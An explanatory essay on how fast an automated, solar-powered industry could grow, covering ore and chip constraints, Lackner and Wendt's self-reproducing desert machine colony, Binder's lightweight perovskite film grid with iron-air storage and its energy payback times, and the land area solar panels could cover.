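Metals matter much less in the model because mining is only about 1% of output. The average copper ore was roughly 2% metal in 1900 and is 0.5% today. An economy ten times the present size would have to mine ore with about 0.15% copper, which would take about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of metal. Even so, the expected decline in ore quality over the first several doublings lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. The metal-by-metal estimates don't cover gold or silver. One reader calculated that extracting today's output of both from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces, though electronics makers would use less as prices rose.

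Advanced computer chips are a more serious worry. A reader thought that doubling their production could be the main bottleneck, because chip factories are complex and take a long time to equip. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the equipment needed, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times. He conceded that a bottleneck within a broader sector might not show up in the data, and that computing a thousand times more expensive than he assumed would slow growth considerably.

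The tables cannot settle this, because they average the most advanced chips with much simpler ones. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that AI probably would not speed up cutting-edge factories much over a decade. But it considers AI that does only digital work, while the input-output model assumes robots that can also build the factories.

### Possible growth and likely growth

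In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post sharing an interview with Binder, Grilo (2026) comments that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because the calculation assumes machines that can do every job and an economy that reinvests everything, and does not estimate the probability of either.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* accepts the first half of this point, describing the prospect of full automation as a question about technology, not economics. It argues that competition would force reinvestment. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.80 per year and one reinvested only half its output, the other would be about twice as large after two years. That is plausible for rivals, but today Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder estimates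 that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, before any switch to solar power.

Even with full automation, today's economy could not start growing at the maximum rate, because it has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot output rises to tens of millions a year. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *How fast could robot production scale up* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and were doubling output every six months. At that pace they would make ten million a year by about 2030, but the growth in Binder's model also depends on those robots being able to do a human worker's job.

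## A solar-powered machine colony in the desert

Today's factories were not designed to copy themselves, so national accounts cannot show how fast an industry built for that purpose might grow. Klaus Lackner, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Christopher Wendt, a particle physicist at the University of Wisconsin, designed a self-reproducing industry for the desert. The journalist Thomas Bass, in *Robot, Build Thyself*, traces the idea to a summer evening in 1992, when the two friends wondered over beer why scientists no longer proposed big projects. They discussed turning carbon dioxide from the air into rock, but the machinery would cost more than anyone could pay, so they concluded that it would have to build itself.

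In their 1995 paper, *Exponential Growth of Large Self-Reproducing Machine Systems*, Lackner and Wendt looked for a bottleneck or a law of nature that would make such systems impossible, and found none. They did not draw blueprints for actual robots.

### Tracks, ovens and auxons

The colony consists of solar panels, furnaces and many kinds of small robots, which Lackner and Wendt named auxons after the Greek word for "grow". According to Freitas and Merkle, an auxon measures 10 to 30 cm, and there is about one for every 10 square metres. The auxons run on ceramic tracks 10 cm wide, which form a grid of one-metre squares and supply the robots with electricity. Diggers scrape up an inch of soil and transporters carry it to electric ovens. Other auxons shape the ovens' products into machine parts and panels, and assemblers install them. Kilns eight metres long make new track.

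Each auxon senses nearby conditions and responds in a simple way, such as working faster or slower, without direction from a central computer. Lackner wanted the machines to be cheap enough that losing one would not matter. To stop the colony, its owners would broadcast a radio signal that shuts down the panels.

Robot labour would not limit the colony's growth. An inch of soil weighs about 40 kg per square metre, so the soil for another 10 square metres weighs 400 kg. At the claimed growth rate, each auxon would have to move about 3 kg a day, or 30 kg if ten machines handled every load in turn.

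### Turning soil into metal

Ordinary soil contains plenty of silicon, aluminium and iron, but nearly all of it is bound to oxygen. The molten salt in today's aluminium smelters contains fluorine, which is scarce in soil, so Lackner and Wendt devised a cycle that removes the oxygen with silicon and carbon instead:

1. Furnaces heat soil with silicon, which takes the oxygen from iron, sodium, potassium and magnesium and becomes quartz.
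2. Carbon takes the oxygen from the quartz, which leaves silicon and carbon monoxide. Carbon also frees the aluminium.
3. Hydrogen reacts with the carbon monoxide to give carbon and water.
4. Electricity splits the water into hydrogen and oxygen, and the cycle starts again.

The hottest steps need up to 2,300°C. Bass reports that Reynolds Metals built a pilot plant that made aluminium with carbon, which worked but cost too much.

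The colony recycles its carbon and hydrogen, so its electricity must supply all the energy for extracting the metals. For each kilogram of silicon, the reaction between quartz and carbon absorbs about 25 MJ, and splitting water to recover the hydrogen takes another 26 MJ with present-day equipment. The total is about 50 MJ, compared with a thermodynamic minimum of 30 MJ, and excludes heat lost from the furnaces.

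Heating soil to 2,300°C takes roughly 3 MJ/kg, or 120 MJ for the inch beneath each square metre. If the soil has the same composition as average rock, separating it completely into its elements would take at least about 13 MJ/kg, or just over 500 MJ per square metre. That is about all the energy the colony has for everything it builds, as calculated below. Most of the soil would therefore have to stay as oxides, in the form of glass and ceramic track.

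### Why the colony uses only common elements

Poor ore slows a growing colony, because the energy spent processing extra dirt delays the next solar panel. Lackner and Wendt, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, say that processing much more material than the colony uses would "drastically inflate the energy requirements and slow the growth rate". Bass writes that poor ore is no problem for a system with unlimited energy, because it can process more dirt, but a growing colony's energy is limited.

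Average rock contains about 60 grams of copper per tonne, so a colony that used just 100 grams of copper per square metre would have to process 1.7 tonnes of rock per square metre, 40 times the mass of the inch of soil. Crushing that rock would take about 170 MJ, and putting it all through the furnaces would take around 5,000 MJ.

According to McKendrick's *The Original Sky Scrubber*, Lackner and Wendt thought that relying on raw dirt was the most likely bottleneck. They proposed redesigning or eliminating any part that needed rarer elements such as copper or platinum. Hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen would come from air and rainwater.

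### A million square kilometres

Lackner and Wendt had in mind a colony of a million square kilometres. Kolbert (2017), in *Can Carbon-Dioxide Removal Save the World?*, points out that this is larger than Nigeria but smaller than many deserts. Bass gives its output as 25 times the world's electricity production at the time, which averaged about 1.5 TW. The colony would therefore deliver 38 watts per square metre, or 38 TW in total, nearly twice the world's present power use. Lackner and Wendt calculated that this could, within five years, remove all the carbon dioxide people had emitted. Five years of output would be about 6,000 EJ, roughly what the world now uses in ten years.

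The output of 38 watts per square metre looks optimistic for 1995 but reasonable today. Sunlight at a good site averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night, so the colony would have to convert 19% of the sunlight falling on its whole area, including the tracks, which take up about a fifth of the ground. Modern panels covering the rest would deliver about 28 watts per square metre of colony after the usual losses, and about 37 watts in the sunniest deserts. Commercial panels of the 1990s would have delivered much less.

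Bass describes a colony that starts at the size of a football field, doubles every six months and could cover North America in ten years. At that rate it would take 16 years, or 32 doublings. Ten years would allow only 20 doublings, which would bring the colony to about 5,600 square kilometres, less than the New Mexico missile range where he sets the story. Reaching a million square kilometres would take 27 or 28 doublings.

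A single colony of that size would also have to send a lot of power to its edge, because it can grow only there and most of its panels lie far inside. If the colony were a disc, each metre of the rim would receive 11 megawatts from the interior, and the average panel would be nearly 190 km from the rim. Long-distance lines to carry this power would add only about a week to the payback time, but the ceramic track could not carry it. Starting many small colonies would avoid the problem for most of the growth.

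### The doubling time and the energy it allows

Freitas and Merkle give a replication time of about 1.2 × 10⁷ seconds (139 days, or 4.6 months), which is within the claimed range of three to six months per doubling. This is a growth rate of 0.005 per day, or 1.8 per year, nearly four times the maximum derived from US national accounts for an economy running on solar farms.

The colony's growth rate also limits the energy it can use to build each new square metre. By the simple bound, an industry that doubles in 139 days must have an energy payback time of no more than 200 days. A square metre that delivers 30 watts produces about 520 MJ in that time, which must supply the energy for the panels, track, robots, furnaces and everything else.

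| Doubling time | Longest possible payback time | Energy available at 30 W per m² | Energy available at 38 W per m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 132 days | 340 MJ | 430 MJ |
| 4.6 months | 200 days | 520 MJ | 660 MJ |
| 6 months | 263 days | 680 MJ | 870 MJ |

The claim was far from achievable with the technology of 1995. Solar arrays of the early 1990s had an energy payback time of about five years, so a colony that built them could not have doubled in less than three and a half years, even if its robots and furnaces had taken no energy to make.

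Today the claim is close to possible. A new silicon array takes about 655 MJ per square metre, or 524 MJ per square metre of colony if panels cover four-fifths of the ground. At 30 watts, the panels alone would use the whole 520 MJ. At 38 watts there is a little to spare:

| Part of the colony | Assumption | Energy (MJ per m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Panels, mounting and cables | four-fifths of the ground | 524 |
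| Plants that make them | average breakeven time of 30 days | 79 |
| Auxons | 2 kg at 19 MJ/kg, as for a machine tool | 38 |
| Ceramic track | 4.4 kg at 3 MJ/kg, as for firebrick | 13 |
| Total | | 654 |

The total just fits within the 660 MJ available for a doubling time of 4.6 months, but only under generous assumptions. If building the auxons took as much energy per kilogram as building a small industrial robot arm, they would need 180 MJ instead of 38 MJ. A one-month delay between using the energy and getting power from the new panels would cut the available energy by 14%. The panel figure is also based on today's supply chain, which starts with rich ore and fairly pure quartz instead of desert soil.

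Night is a bigger problem, because McKendrick describes machines that work around the clock, which would require storage. Lithium batteries would add about 360 MJ per square metre, more than half the available energy. Without storage, the furnaces would cool every evening and stand idle until morning.

Lighter panels would help most. A colony could save up to 195 MJ per square metre by fixing its panels directly to the track, without aluminium frames or steel mounts. That saving could make up for the delay and for extra furnace heat. Considering energy alone, a doubling time of about six months looks plausible in a very sunny desert with panels not much different from today's. A doubling time of three months looks implausible because the panels alone would take more than the 430 MJ available.

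### The missing parts list

Freitas and Merkle's main criticism is that Lackner and Wendt never showed that the colony could make everything it needs. Lackner and Wendt list the elements in the soil, and the chemicals in their separation cycle contain only those elements. But they do not say what the auxons, conveyors, crucibles, furnaces, high-temperature sensors and chip factory are made of.

Present-day solar cells show how much a full list could matter. In Stucki's inventory, a square metre of cells takes about three grams of metal paste, mostly silver, for its electrical contacts. Getting that silver from average rock would mean processing more than 30 tonnes, and crushing the rock alone would take several times the colony's whole energy budget. The same square metre takes about 240 grams of hydrogen fluoride, which contains several times as much fluorine as the inch of soil beneath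 the cells. It also takes about 120 kg of water, roughly what falls on a square metre of the New Mexico desert in six months. A colony could use aluminium contacts and recycle most of the water and acid, but each change needs a working process and more equipment.

Avoiding rare elements also rules out some ways of saving energy. *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment* (2026) estimates that tandem panels containing silicon take nearly six times as much energy to make as silicon-free perovskite tandems. Recent factory data suggest a smaller gap, since glass, frame and plastic account for about half the energy in a silicon module. In any case, these perovskites contain lead and iodine, and extracting a gram of iodine would require about two tonnes of average rock.

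Freitas and Merkle also doubt the furnaces. Hydrogen leaks easily through hot materials and could explode in air, and Lackner and Wendt acknowledge that the potential for leakage at 1,800°C is very high. Other designers of self-reproducing factories chose to dissolve the rock in hydrofluoric acid, which works at lower temperatures, gives purer products, and needs less insulation. However, this method requires fluorine, which Lackner and Wendt wanted to avoid. A plant can reuse its acid, so the choice depends on how much is lost in each cycle, because an inch of average soil contains only about 20 grams of fluorine per square metre.

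Freitas and Merkle think that large, slow replicators are poor investments. A millionfold expansion requires 20 doublings, which would take auxons seven or eight years, and by then the design may be obsolete. They assume that investors must pay skilled people to operate the machines by remote control and get nothing back while the system grows. Their argument is weaker for auxons, which would mostly run themselves and could sell some electricity while growing, though a colony that sold half its output would take twice as long to double.

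Bass reports that Lackner and Wendt hoped to start designing prototypes within a few months and estimated that the system would cost between $1 billion and $100 billion to develop. Kolbert writes that Lackner later set aside the self-replicating machines and turned to capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

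## A minimal solar grid designed to reproduce quickly

Lackner and Wendt's colony could not double in three months because its solar panels would take too much energy to build. An ordinary array takes about 655 MJ per square metre to make, and at a sunny site it needs more than seven months to generate that much energy. A faster-growing industry would need much lighter panels.

In 2025, two readers debated how fast solar-powered industry could copy itself in the comments under Davidson and Hadshar's post on the industrial explosion. One cited a review of published studies that put the payback time of solar panels at one to four years, and argued that a solar-powered factory would therefore need at least a year to copy itself, and several years if it also had to build storage and its own machinery. The other replied that the laws of physics allow doubling in a day or two, since some plants,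 such as duckweed, double that quickly.

Duckweed is a tiny plant that floats on ponds in a thin mat. If it stores 3% of the sunlight at a site averaging 200 watts per square metre, each square metre gains about 0.5 MJ a day, enough for 30 grams of dry matter. A mat with 50 grams of dry matter per square metre could therefore replace itself in under two days. A glass solar module with its frame and mount weighs about 23 kg per square metre. The reader who had proposed the limit mostly accepted the point, but expected the energy needed to make a panel to stop falling once panels became fragile, because panels on Earth have to survive windstorms.

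In *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (June 2026), Binder designed a complete power system nearly as light as this. Its panels, cables, converters, power lines and batteries each use the least material that would still work for a year. Binder allowed for decades of engineering progress but ruled out atomic-scale manufacturing. He chose solar power because fossil fuels run out and release carbon dioxide, and nuclear reactors take a long time to build. He thinks that, on physical grounds alone, all three could repay the energy used to build them within days or weeks.

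The design saves energy by making each layer as thin as possible, because thickness can vary far more than the energy needed to make a kilogram of material. Most of the mass of an ordinary solar farm is there to make it last 25 years outdoors, and a fast-growing grid gains little from lasting that long.

### A panel like plastic sheeting

The panel is a plastic film that a machine unrolls over the ground, like the sheeting farmers lay around crops, and pins down with steel staples. Inside the film are two perovskite layers, each half a micrometre thick, which is enough to capture about 99% of the light that each layer can use. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one absorbs the near-infrared light that passes through.

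| Part of the panel | Mass (g/m²) | Energy (MJ/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic films | 67.8 | 1.90 |
| Aluminium oxide moisture barriers | 6.0 | 1.20 |
| Two perovskite layers | 4.8 | 0.29 |
| Electrical contacts and related layers | 5.9 | 0.17 |
| Steel staples | 11.0 | 0.14 |
| Scratch-resistant silica coating | 4.0 | 0.06 |
| Extruding and laminating the film | – | 0.32 |
| Total | 99.5 | 4.08 |

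The film is about 85 micrometres thick, slightly thinner than printer paper. Nearly half the energy needed to make it goes into the plastic, which gives it strength and shields the perovskite from ultraviolet light. The perovskite accounts for only 7%.

Glass makes up more than 70% of an ordinary module's mass, according to *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment*. By the figures given earlier, such a module and its mount take about 605 MJ per square metre to make. The film takes about 150 times less energy per square metre and weighs about 230 times less. It takes more energy per kilogram, 41 MJ against 27, so the whole saving comes from using less material.

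Binder assumes that the film turns 25% of sunlight into electricity, at a site that averages 200 watts of sunlight per square metre over day and night. Dirt, heat and wiring reduce the output by a fifth, to 40 watts per square metre. At that rate, the film takes about 28 hours to generate the 4.08 MJ per square metre needed to make it.

### Cables, converters and power lines

Each hectare of film feeds a converter at its centre. Copper cables collect the current at 1,500 volts, the usual maximum for solar farms, and the converter raises the voltage for the long-distance line. The cables and converter must handle the noon peak, about five times the average output. Converters today would use silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for an industry that doubles in weeks. Binder used ordinary silicon instead, which makes the converter's iron core about 2.7 times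 heavier.

The cables take 0.51 MJ per square metre of panel to make and the converter takes 1.43 MJ, together almost half as much energy as the film. The panel, cables and converter total 6.0 MJ per square metre, or 0.15 MJ per watt of average output. If a factory stood beside the panels and ran only in daylight, its power supply would have an energy payback time of 1.7 days.

Sending the power elsewhere takes more energy. The design uses bare aluminium conductors on steel towers, at 500,000 volts above and below ground potential. With a million volts between the two conductors, a kilowatt needs a current of one milliampere. If the line may lose a tenth of its power over 1,000 km, it needs about 3 grams of aluminium per kilowatt for each kilometre, by Ohm's law. A higher voltage would save aluminium but require taller, heavier towers, and the total energy required changes little near the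 chosen voltage. Sodium would conduct slightly more for the energy used to produce it, but it melts easily and reacts with water.

The towers need 13 grams of steel per kilowatt for each kilometre, so a 1,000 km line embodies 0.44 MJ per watt, over four times as much as the panels that feed it. The line is the most energy-intensive part of the design and one of the most familiar, and its embodied energy is close to the 0.48 MJ per watt estimated earlier for lines on the scale of China's largest.

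A line carrying power straight from the panels needs still more metal, because its current rises and falls with the sun and resistive losses grow with the square of the current. For a current that follows half a sine wave by day and stops at night, the average of the square is π²/4, or about 2.5, times the square of the average. The line therefore needs about 2.5 times as much conductor to have the same losses as a line carrying the same average current steadily.

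### Why storage costs so much energy

Batteries store energy in chemical bonds, whose strength limits how much energy a kilogram of battery can hold and determines how much it takes to extract the battery's materials from their ores. A battery therefore usually takes far more energy to make than it can hold, unless its main ingredient needs almost no processing.

Iron ore is such an ingredient. An iron-air battery charges by using electricity to remove oxygen from the ore, leaving metallic iron, and discharges by letting the iron rust in air. In Binder's design, each megajoule of storage capacity needs 480 grams of ore concentrate, which takes only 0.07 MJ to produce. The whole battery takes 3.8 MJ to make per megajoule of capacity, compared with about 190 MJ for lithium batteries at the 700 MJ per kilowatt-hour assumed earlier.

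The largest energy input is the first charge, at 1.44 MJ. It takes three electrons to turn each iron atom in the ore into metal, but only two in each later cycle, because iron in the rust that the battery forms lacks two electrons instead of three. The battery never gives back the energy used for the extra electron. Another 0.81 MJ goes into a fine nickel mesh that weighs only 6 grams, and 0.37 MJ into the steel coolers that remove waste heat.

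The cell takes little energy to make, but it is inefficient. It charges at about 1.55 volts and discharges at about 1.0, and with its other losses it returns only 55% of the energy put in, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium batteries. To make up for these losses, the field needs about 35% more panels, cables and converters than one without storage.

The trade is still worthwhile for a fast-growing industry. Storing about half a day's output in iron-air batteries adds 0.17 MJ per watt, which lengthens the energy payback time by two days. Lithium batteries of the same capacity would lengthen it by over three months.

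Pumped water or compressed air in salt caverns would take even less energy to build, below 1 MJ per megajoule of storage capacity, but there are far too few suitable sites. Hot rock or sand could store energy anywhere, but the equipment that turns the heat back into electricity raises the construction energy above 1 MJ per megajoule, and much of the stored energy is lost in the conversion.

### One payback from start to finish

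Suppose the grid stores energy overnight and delivers it 1,000 km away. Each square metre of panel takes 4.08 MJ to make and yields 40 watts, or 0.102 MJ per watt. The field needs 35% more panels to offset battery losses, then 12% more to offset line losses, which raises the panel energy to 0.154 MJ per delivered watt. The same corrections apply to the cables and converters. The line takes 0.44 MJ per watt before accounting for its own losses and about 0.50 MJ after.

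| Part of the grid | Energy per watt delivered (MJ) | Days of output needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 1.8 |
| Cables and converters | 0.073 | 0.8 |
| Power line | 0.499 | 5.8 |
| Batteries | 0.174 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.900 | 10.4 |

One watt delivers 0.0864 MJ in a day, so the grid takes 10.4 days to produce the 0.900 MJ per watt needed to build it. Freight and installation add little to this time. Moving every part 1,000 km at the efficiency of rail adds about 0.3 MJ/kg, and installing the towers with a one-kilowatt robot that worked as long as a human crew would add less than 0.1 MJ/kg.

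Distance matters more than storage:

| Distance to the customer | Payback without storage (days) | Payback with storage (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 100 km | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 500 km | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 | 10.4 |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 | 28.4 |

Over short distances, batteries take more energy to make than they save. Somewhere between 500 and 1,000 km they begin to save more than they take, because a line that runs steadily through the night needs much less aluminium. If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum energy to make, payback times would be roughly three to four times shorter, or 3.4 days for the 1,000 km grid with storage. Building the factories close to the panels would therefore help more than reaching those minimums.

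### Why factories and delays take over

With a payback time of 10.4 days, the simple bound allows a doubling every 7.2 days, or every 29 hours for the grid that needs neither batteries nor a long line. At these speeds, delays that are negligible in today's solar industry become important. A field that robots finish at sunset produces nothing until morning. Stringing and testing a power line takes a day and a half. Installing the batteries, charging them for the first time and waiting for sunrise takes two days. Refining copper and nickel takes a week, but these metals account for only about 4% of the energy, so they add little to the average delay.

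These steps put the average lag at about two to three days if all the factories are in one place and no material waits. Real supply chains are slower. Each joule passes through two or three transport stages between the mine and the finished grid, so each idle day per stage adds two or three days to the lag. With ten idle days per stage, the lag equation gives a doubling time of about 19 days for the 1,000 km grid with storage, before counting the factories.

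Building the factories takes even more energy. Binder calculated B, the factory term in the quadratic growth equation, from the breakeven times of the 36 processes that make the grid. For the 1,000 km grid with storage, B is 154 days². Smelting aluminium accounts for 46 of this, making transmission towers for 29, and making silicon power switches for 17. The switches take barely 1% of the grid's direct energy but account for 11% of B, because semiconductor factories take a long time to handle as much energy as was used to build them.

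With a payback time of 10.4 days and a B of 154 days², the growth rate is 0.054 per day and the grid doubles every 13 days. At this rate, 44% of its energy goes into factories. Most plants take two or three weeks to build, which raises the doubling time to 16 days.

| Design | Payback (days) | B (days²) | Doubling, payback only (days) | Doubling, with factories (days) | Doubling, with factories and lags (days) |
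|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the panels, no storage | 1.7 | 77 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| At the panels, with storage | 4.3 | 66 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 443 | 8.5 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 154 | 7.2 | 13 | 16 |

The fastest grid's energy payback time is one sixth that of the 1,000 km grid with storage, but it doubles less than twice as fast. Factories take about 82% of its energy. Halving the energy embodied in every part of the grid would cut its doubling time before lags only from 6.7 to 4.6 days. Grids without storage also spend energy on factories that stand idle at night, which is one reason B is so large for the 1,000 km grid without batteries.

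All four doubling times are based on material moving straight from one process to the next. If every stage took up to twelve days longer, the doubling times would still be between about ten days and a month.

### Heavier factories

Binder worked out the design with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.8 helped to size the plants and estimated how long each would take to build. Nobody has built these plants, but the doubling time is not very sensitive to errors in their breakeven times, because it grows more slowly than they do. If every plant had twice the estimated breakeven time, the 1,000 km grid with storage would double in 16 days instead of 13, not counting lags.

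The quadratic also leaves out the factories that build other factories. If every generation of factories had an average breakeven time of 15 days, counting all the generations would raise the doubling time from 13 days to about 17.5.

Binder also ran the calculation with today's factories. He priced the grid's materials at 2017 levels and used the US input-output tables to account for the buildings, machines and suppliers that American industry uses. The growth rate fell to 7.8 per year, a doubling time of 32 days, again before lags. This figure is better supported because it relies on the proposed design only for the grid, not for the plants that make it. The doubling time is less than a tenth of the 17 months that the same tables give for an economy built around ordinary solar farms, but this comparison overstates the thin grid's advantage because the 17 months include the rest of the economy.

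### The untested parts

No company makes a panel like this one. Binder expects modules to reach 22 to 25% efficiency, and the calculation uses 25%. The review of perovskite tandems lists a record of 30.1% for small laboratory cells with two perovskite layers, which leaves some room for the efficiency lost in a full-sized sheet.

The larger doubt is the durability of perovskites. Silicon modules last 25 to 30 years, while nobody knows how long perovskites will last outdoors. *Divergent Solid-state Conversion Pathways in Evaporated All-perovskite Tandem Solar Cells* (2026) describes a cell whose two perovskite layers were deposited by a new evaporation method. It converted 19.2% of the light and kept at least 80% of its output for more than 130 hours of continuous full sunlight. Panels at the site Binder assumes receive that much light in about 27 days, and about 1,750 hours' worth in a year.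 Sealed cells kept at 65°C fell to 80% of their initial efficiency, on average, after 1,200 hours, or 50 days. Other cells may last longer, but these results fall far short of a year in the desert.

A short panel life would do little harm to a grid that doubles every 16 days, because most of the panels it had ever made would be too new to have failed. If panels failed after 27 days, the grid would have to make about 45% more of them, which would add less than a day to the payback time. After growth stopped, replacing panels every 27 days would still take about 7% of the grid's output. The discarded panels would also leave a great deal of lead-bearing film to collect and recycle.

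Wind could destroy a panel much sooner. The film's weight presses on the ground with about one pascal, while a wind of 20 metres per second has a dynamic pressure of about 240 pascals. The staples holding the film down weigh eleven grams per square metre, which is only about 20 cm of wire 3 mm thick. Using ten times as much steel would add about half a day to the payback time, so wind does not seem to rule out the design. The film could still tear, and only field trials would show how often.

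The energy needed for the moisture barrier could matter more. Binder estimates that the aluminium oxide takes 200 MJ/kg, assuming a fast coating process, but makers of flexible electronics use a slower one that builds up the barrier one atomic layer at a time. If the barrier took ten times as much energy as he assumes, the payback time of the 1,000 km grid with storage would rise from 10.4 days to about 15 days.

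Binder considers the catalyst that helps the battery take up oxygen to be the biggest open question about storage. Experimenters have run it for hundreds of hours, compared with the 8,760 hours in a year. Simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%. This would require about 6% more panels, cables and converters, but would add only a few hours to the payback time.

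Together, these uncertainties could plausibly double the payback time, but they are unlikely to bring it back to a year. More than half of the payback time comes from the power line, which uses ordinary aluminium and steel. The perovskite needs iodine and caesium, which would run short as the grid grew to several times present world power use. This would limit the grid's size but not how fast it grows early on.

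### Robots, chips and the rest of industry

The calculation covers only the power grid and the factories that make it. It assumes that robot labour is abundant, but robots also take energy to make. The small UR5 robot arm discussed earlier has a breakeven time of 184 days. If machines like it used a tenth of the industry's power, the 1,000 km grid with storage would double in about 29 days instead of 17.5, even with the design's light factories. Robots that drew more power for their weight would add less to the doubling time.

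Chips and vehicles could be harder still, since they need long supply chains and precise manufacturing. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up with the grid, but concedes that complex machinery may hold the grid back, and that the limits on such machinery are harder to calculate from physical principles. He thinks tiny machines that did all their work where they collected sunlight could perhaps double their energy supply within several days. Machines that had to store power overnight and send it across a country would still need weeks.

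An economy that built this grid but made everything else with today's methods would double much more slowly, because in the input-output model doubling takes about five and a half months even if energy is free.

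## How much power sunlight, land and fuels can supply

An industry that doubled every 16 days, as Binder's thin solar grid might, would grow from the 20 TW the world uses today to the most that panels on land could deliver in about four months. Its final size would depend on how much sunlight reaches the ground, how much ground panels can cover, and whether the elements in the panels run out first.

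### From sunlight to electricity

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight carries about 1,360 watts per square metre (W/m²). The Earth intercepts a disc of this light 6,370 km in radius, which comes to 174,000 TW. Averaged over the whole globe, the intensity at the top of the atmosphere is a quarter of the full value, or 340 W/m², because half the planet is always dark and most light reaches the lit half at a slant, which halves the average again (IRI, *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*, Columbia University course notes).

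Air and clouds reflect or absorb nearly half of this. According to NASA Earth Observatory, the planet reflects 29% of incoming sunlight, the atmosphere absorbs 23% and the surface absorbs 48%. A panel can also use light that the ground would have reflected, so an average of about 185 W/m² is available at ground level. Clouds cause much of the loss. According to *Earth's Energy Budget Diagram* from UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research, the planet reflects 100 W/m² with clouds and 53 W/m² without them. Cloudless deserts near the tropics therefore get over 250 W/m², about twice as much as Germany.

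Binder's film, at 25% efficiency and after the usual losses, would deliver 40 W/m² at a site with 200 W/m² of sunlight. Better panels would allow little more than one extra doubling, because an ideal cell with two light-absorbing layers would convert about 46% of sunlight and deliver only 92 W/m² even with no other losses.

### What solar farms deliver today

Most real solar farms produce a third of Binder's figure or less. Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, traced the outlines of 736 US solar farms on satellite images. The median farm with fixed panels averaged 12.6 W/m² over the year, and the median farm with panels that follow the Sun averaged 11.1 W/m².

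The gaps between the rows explain most of the difference. Tilted panels shade each other unless the rows stand well apart, so fixed panels typically cover 40 to 50% of the ground and tracking panels 25 to 40%. Panels of that period were also less efficient. A farm that receives 190 W/m² of sunlight delivers 12 W/m², close to the measured median, if its panels cover 45% of the ground, convert 17.5% of the light and lose a fifth of the output. Binder's film lies flat, so it can cover all the ground without shading itself.

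Farms also need land around the panels. At a Nevada project that Bolinger and Bolinger checked, the panels and the gaps between them took up 69% of the leased site. A study of 719 projects in the western United States, reported by pv magazine USA (2025), included roads, fences and buffer zones and found an average of 24.7 watts of rated capacity per square metre. The highest densities come from desert plants in Abu Dhabi. The Al Dhafra plant has 2 GW on just over 20 square kilometres, according to the UAE government's *Solar energy*. Noor Abu Dhabi has about 1.2 GW of panels on 8 square kilometres, an area reported in Energy Global's *Milestone reached for Abu Dhabi solar plant* (2021).

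The table compares these farms with large plants worldwide, using figures from *Global land and solar energy relationships for sustainability*, and with two Indian solar parks listed in *Assessment of East-West (E-W) and South-North (S-N) facing Vertical Bifacial Photovoltaic Modules* (2025). Only the US medians are measured output. The other figures are based on the assumption that western US farms and Al Dhafra run at 25 to 30% of capacity, and Indian parks and Noor Abu Dhabi at 20%. The worldwide figure is based on an assumed plant life of 25 to 30 years.

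| Solar farms | Land counted | Rated capacity (W/m²) | Average output (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western United States, 719 projects | Site with roads, fences and buffers | 25 | 6–7 |
| Bhadla and Pavagada, India | Whole park | 39–40 | 8 |
| Large plants worldwide | Plant area | 57 | 9–11 |
| United States, tracking panels | Panels and gaps | 59 | 11 |
| United States, fixed panels | Panels and gaps | 87 | 13 |
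| Al Dhafra | Whole plant | just under 100 | 25–30 |
| Noor Abu Dhabi | Whole plant | 150 | 30 |
| Binder's film | Film only | 250 | 40 |

Solar farm owners leave gaps between panels because panels cost more than land. A fast-growing industry with ordinary panels would do the same at first, since spacing gives each panel more light and shortens its energy payback time. It would pack panels closely once good land became scarce. The maximum power density is therefore better estimated at 30 to 40 W/m² than at the present density of about 11 W/m².

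Some published ceilings are much lower. Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues (2024) assumed 5.4 W/m² in *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature*, a study of whether astronomers could spot solar panels on a distant planet. At that density, panels on all the Earth's land would supply only 804 TW. The 5.4 W/m² figure comes from a 2018 study that, as Bolinger and Bolinger point out, took its land areas from a small 2013 survey.

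### Eight doublings to cover the land

The Earth has 149 million square kilometres of land. The table shows how much power solar panels could supply if they covered part or all of it, and how many doublings from 20 TW it would take to reach each amount.

| Share of land | Power at 40 W/m² (TW) | Doublings | Power at 11 W/m² (TW) | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 1.6 | 16 | below present use |
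| 10% | 600 | 4.9 | 160 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 6,000 | 8.2 | 1,600 | 6.4 |

The nearly fourfold gap between present practice and Binder's film is less than two doublings. The 6,000 TW is somewhat optimistic, because land gets less than 200 W/m² of sunlight on average and ice covers a tenth of the land. Batteries and long power lines would also waste about a third of the output, leaving about 4,000 TW of delivered power, or 7.6 doublings. Davidson and Hadshar's 10,000 TW for robots would therefore also need panels on a large part of the sea.

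At 40 W/m², supplying the world's present 20 TW with solar panels would take 500,000 square kilometres, about the area of Spain. Each doubling takes as much new land as all the earlier growth together. Panels would cover 11% of the land after five doublings, 21% after six, 43% after seven and 86% after eight. An industry that doubled every month would go from a tenth of the land to all of it in a little over three months.

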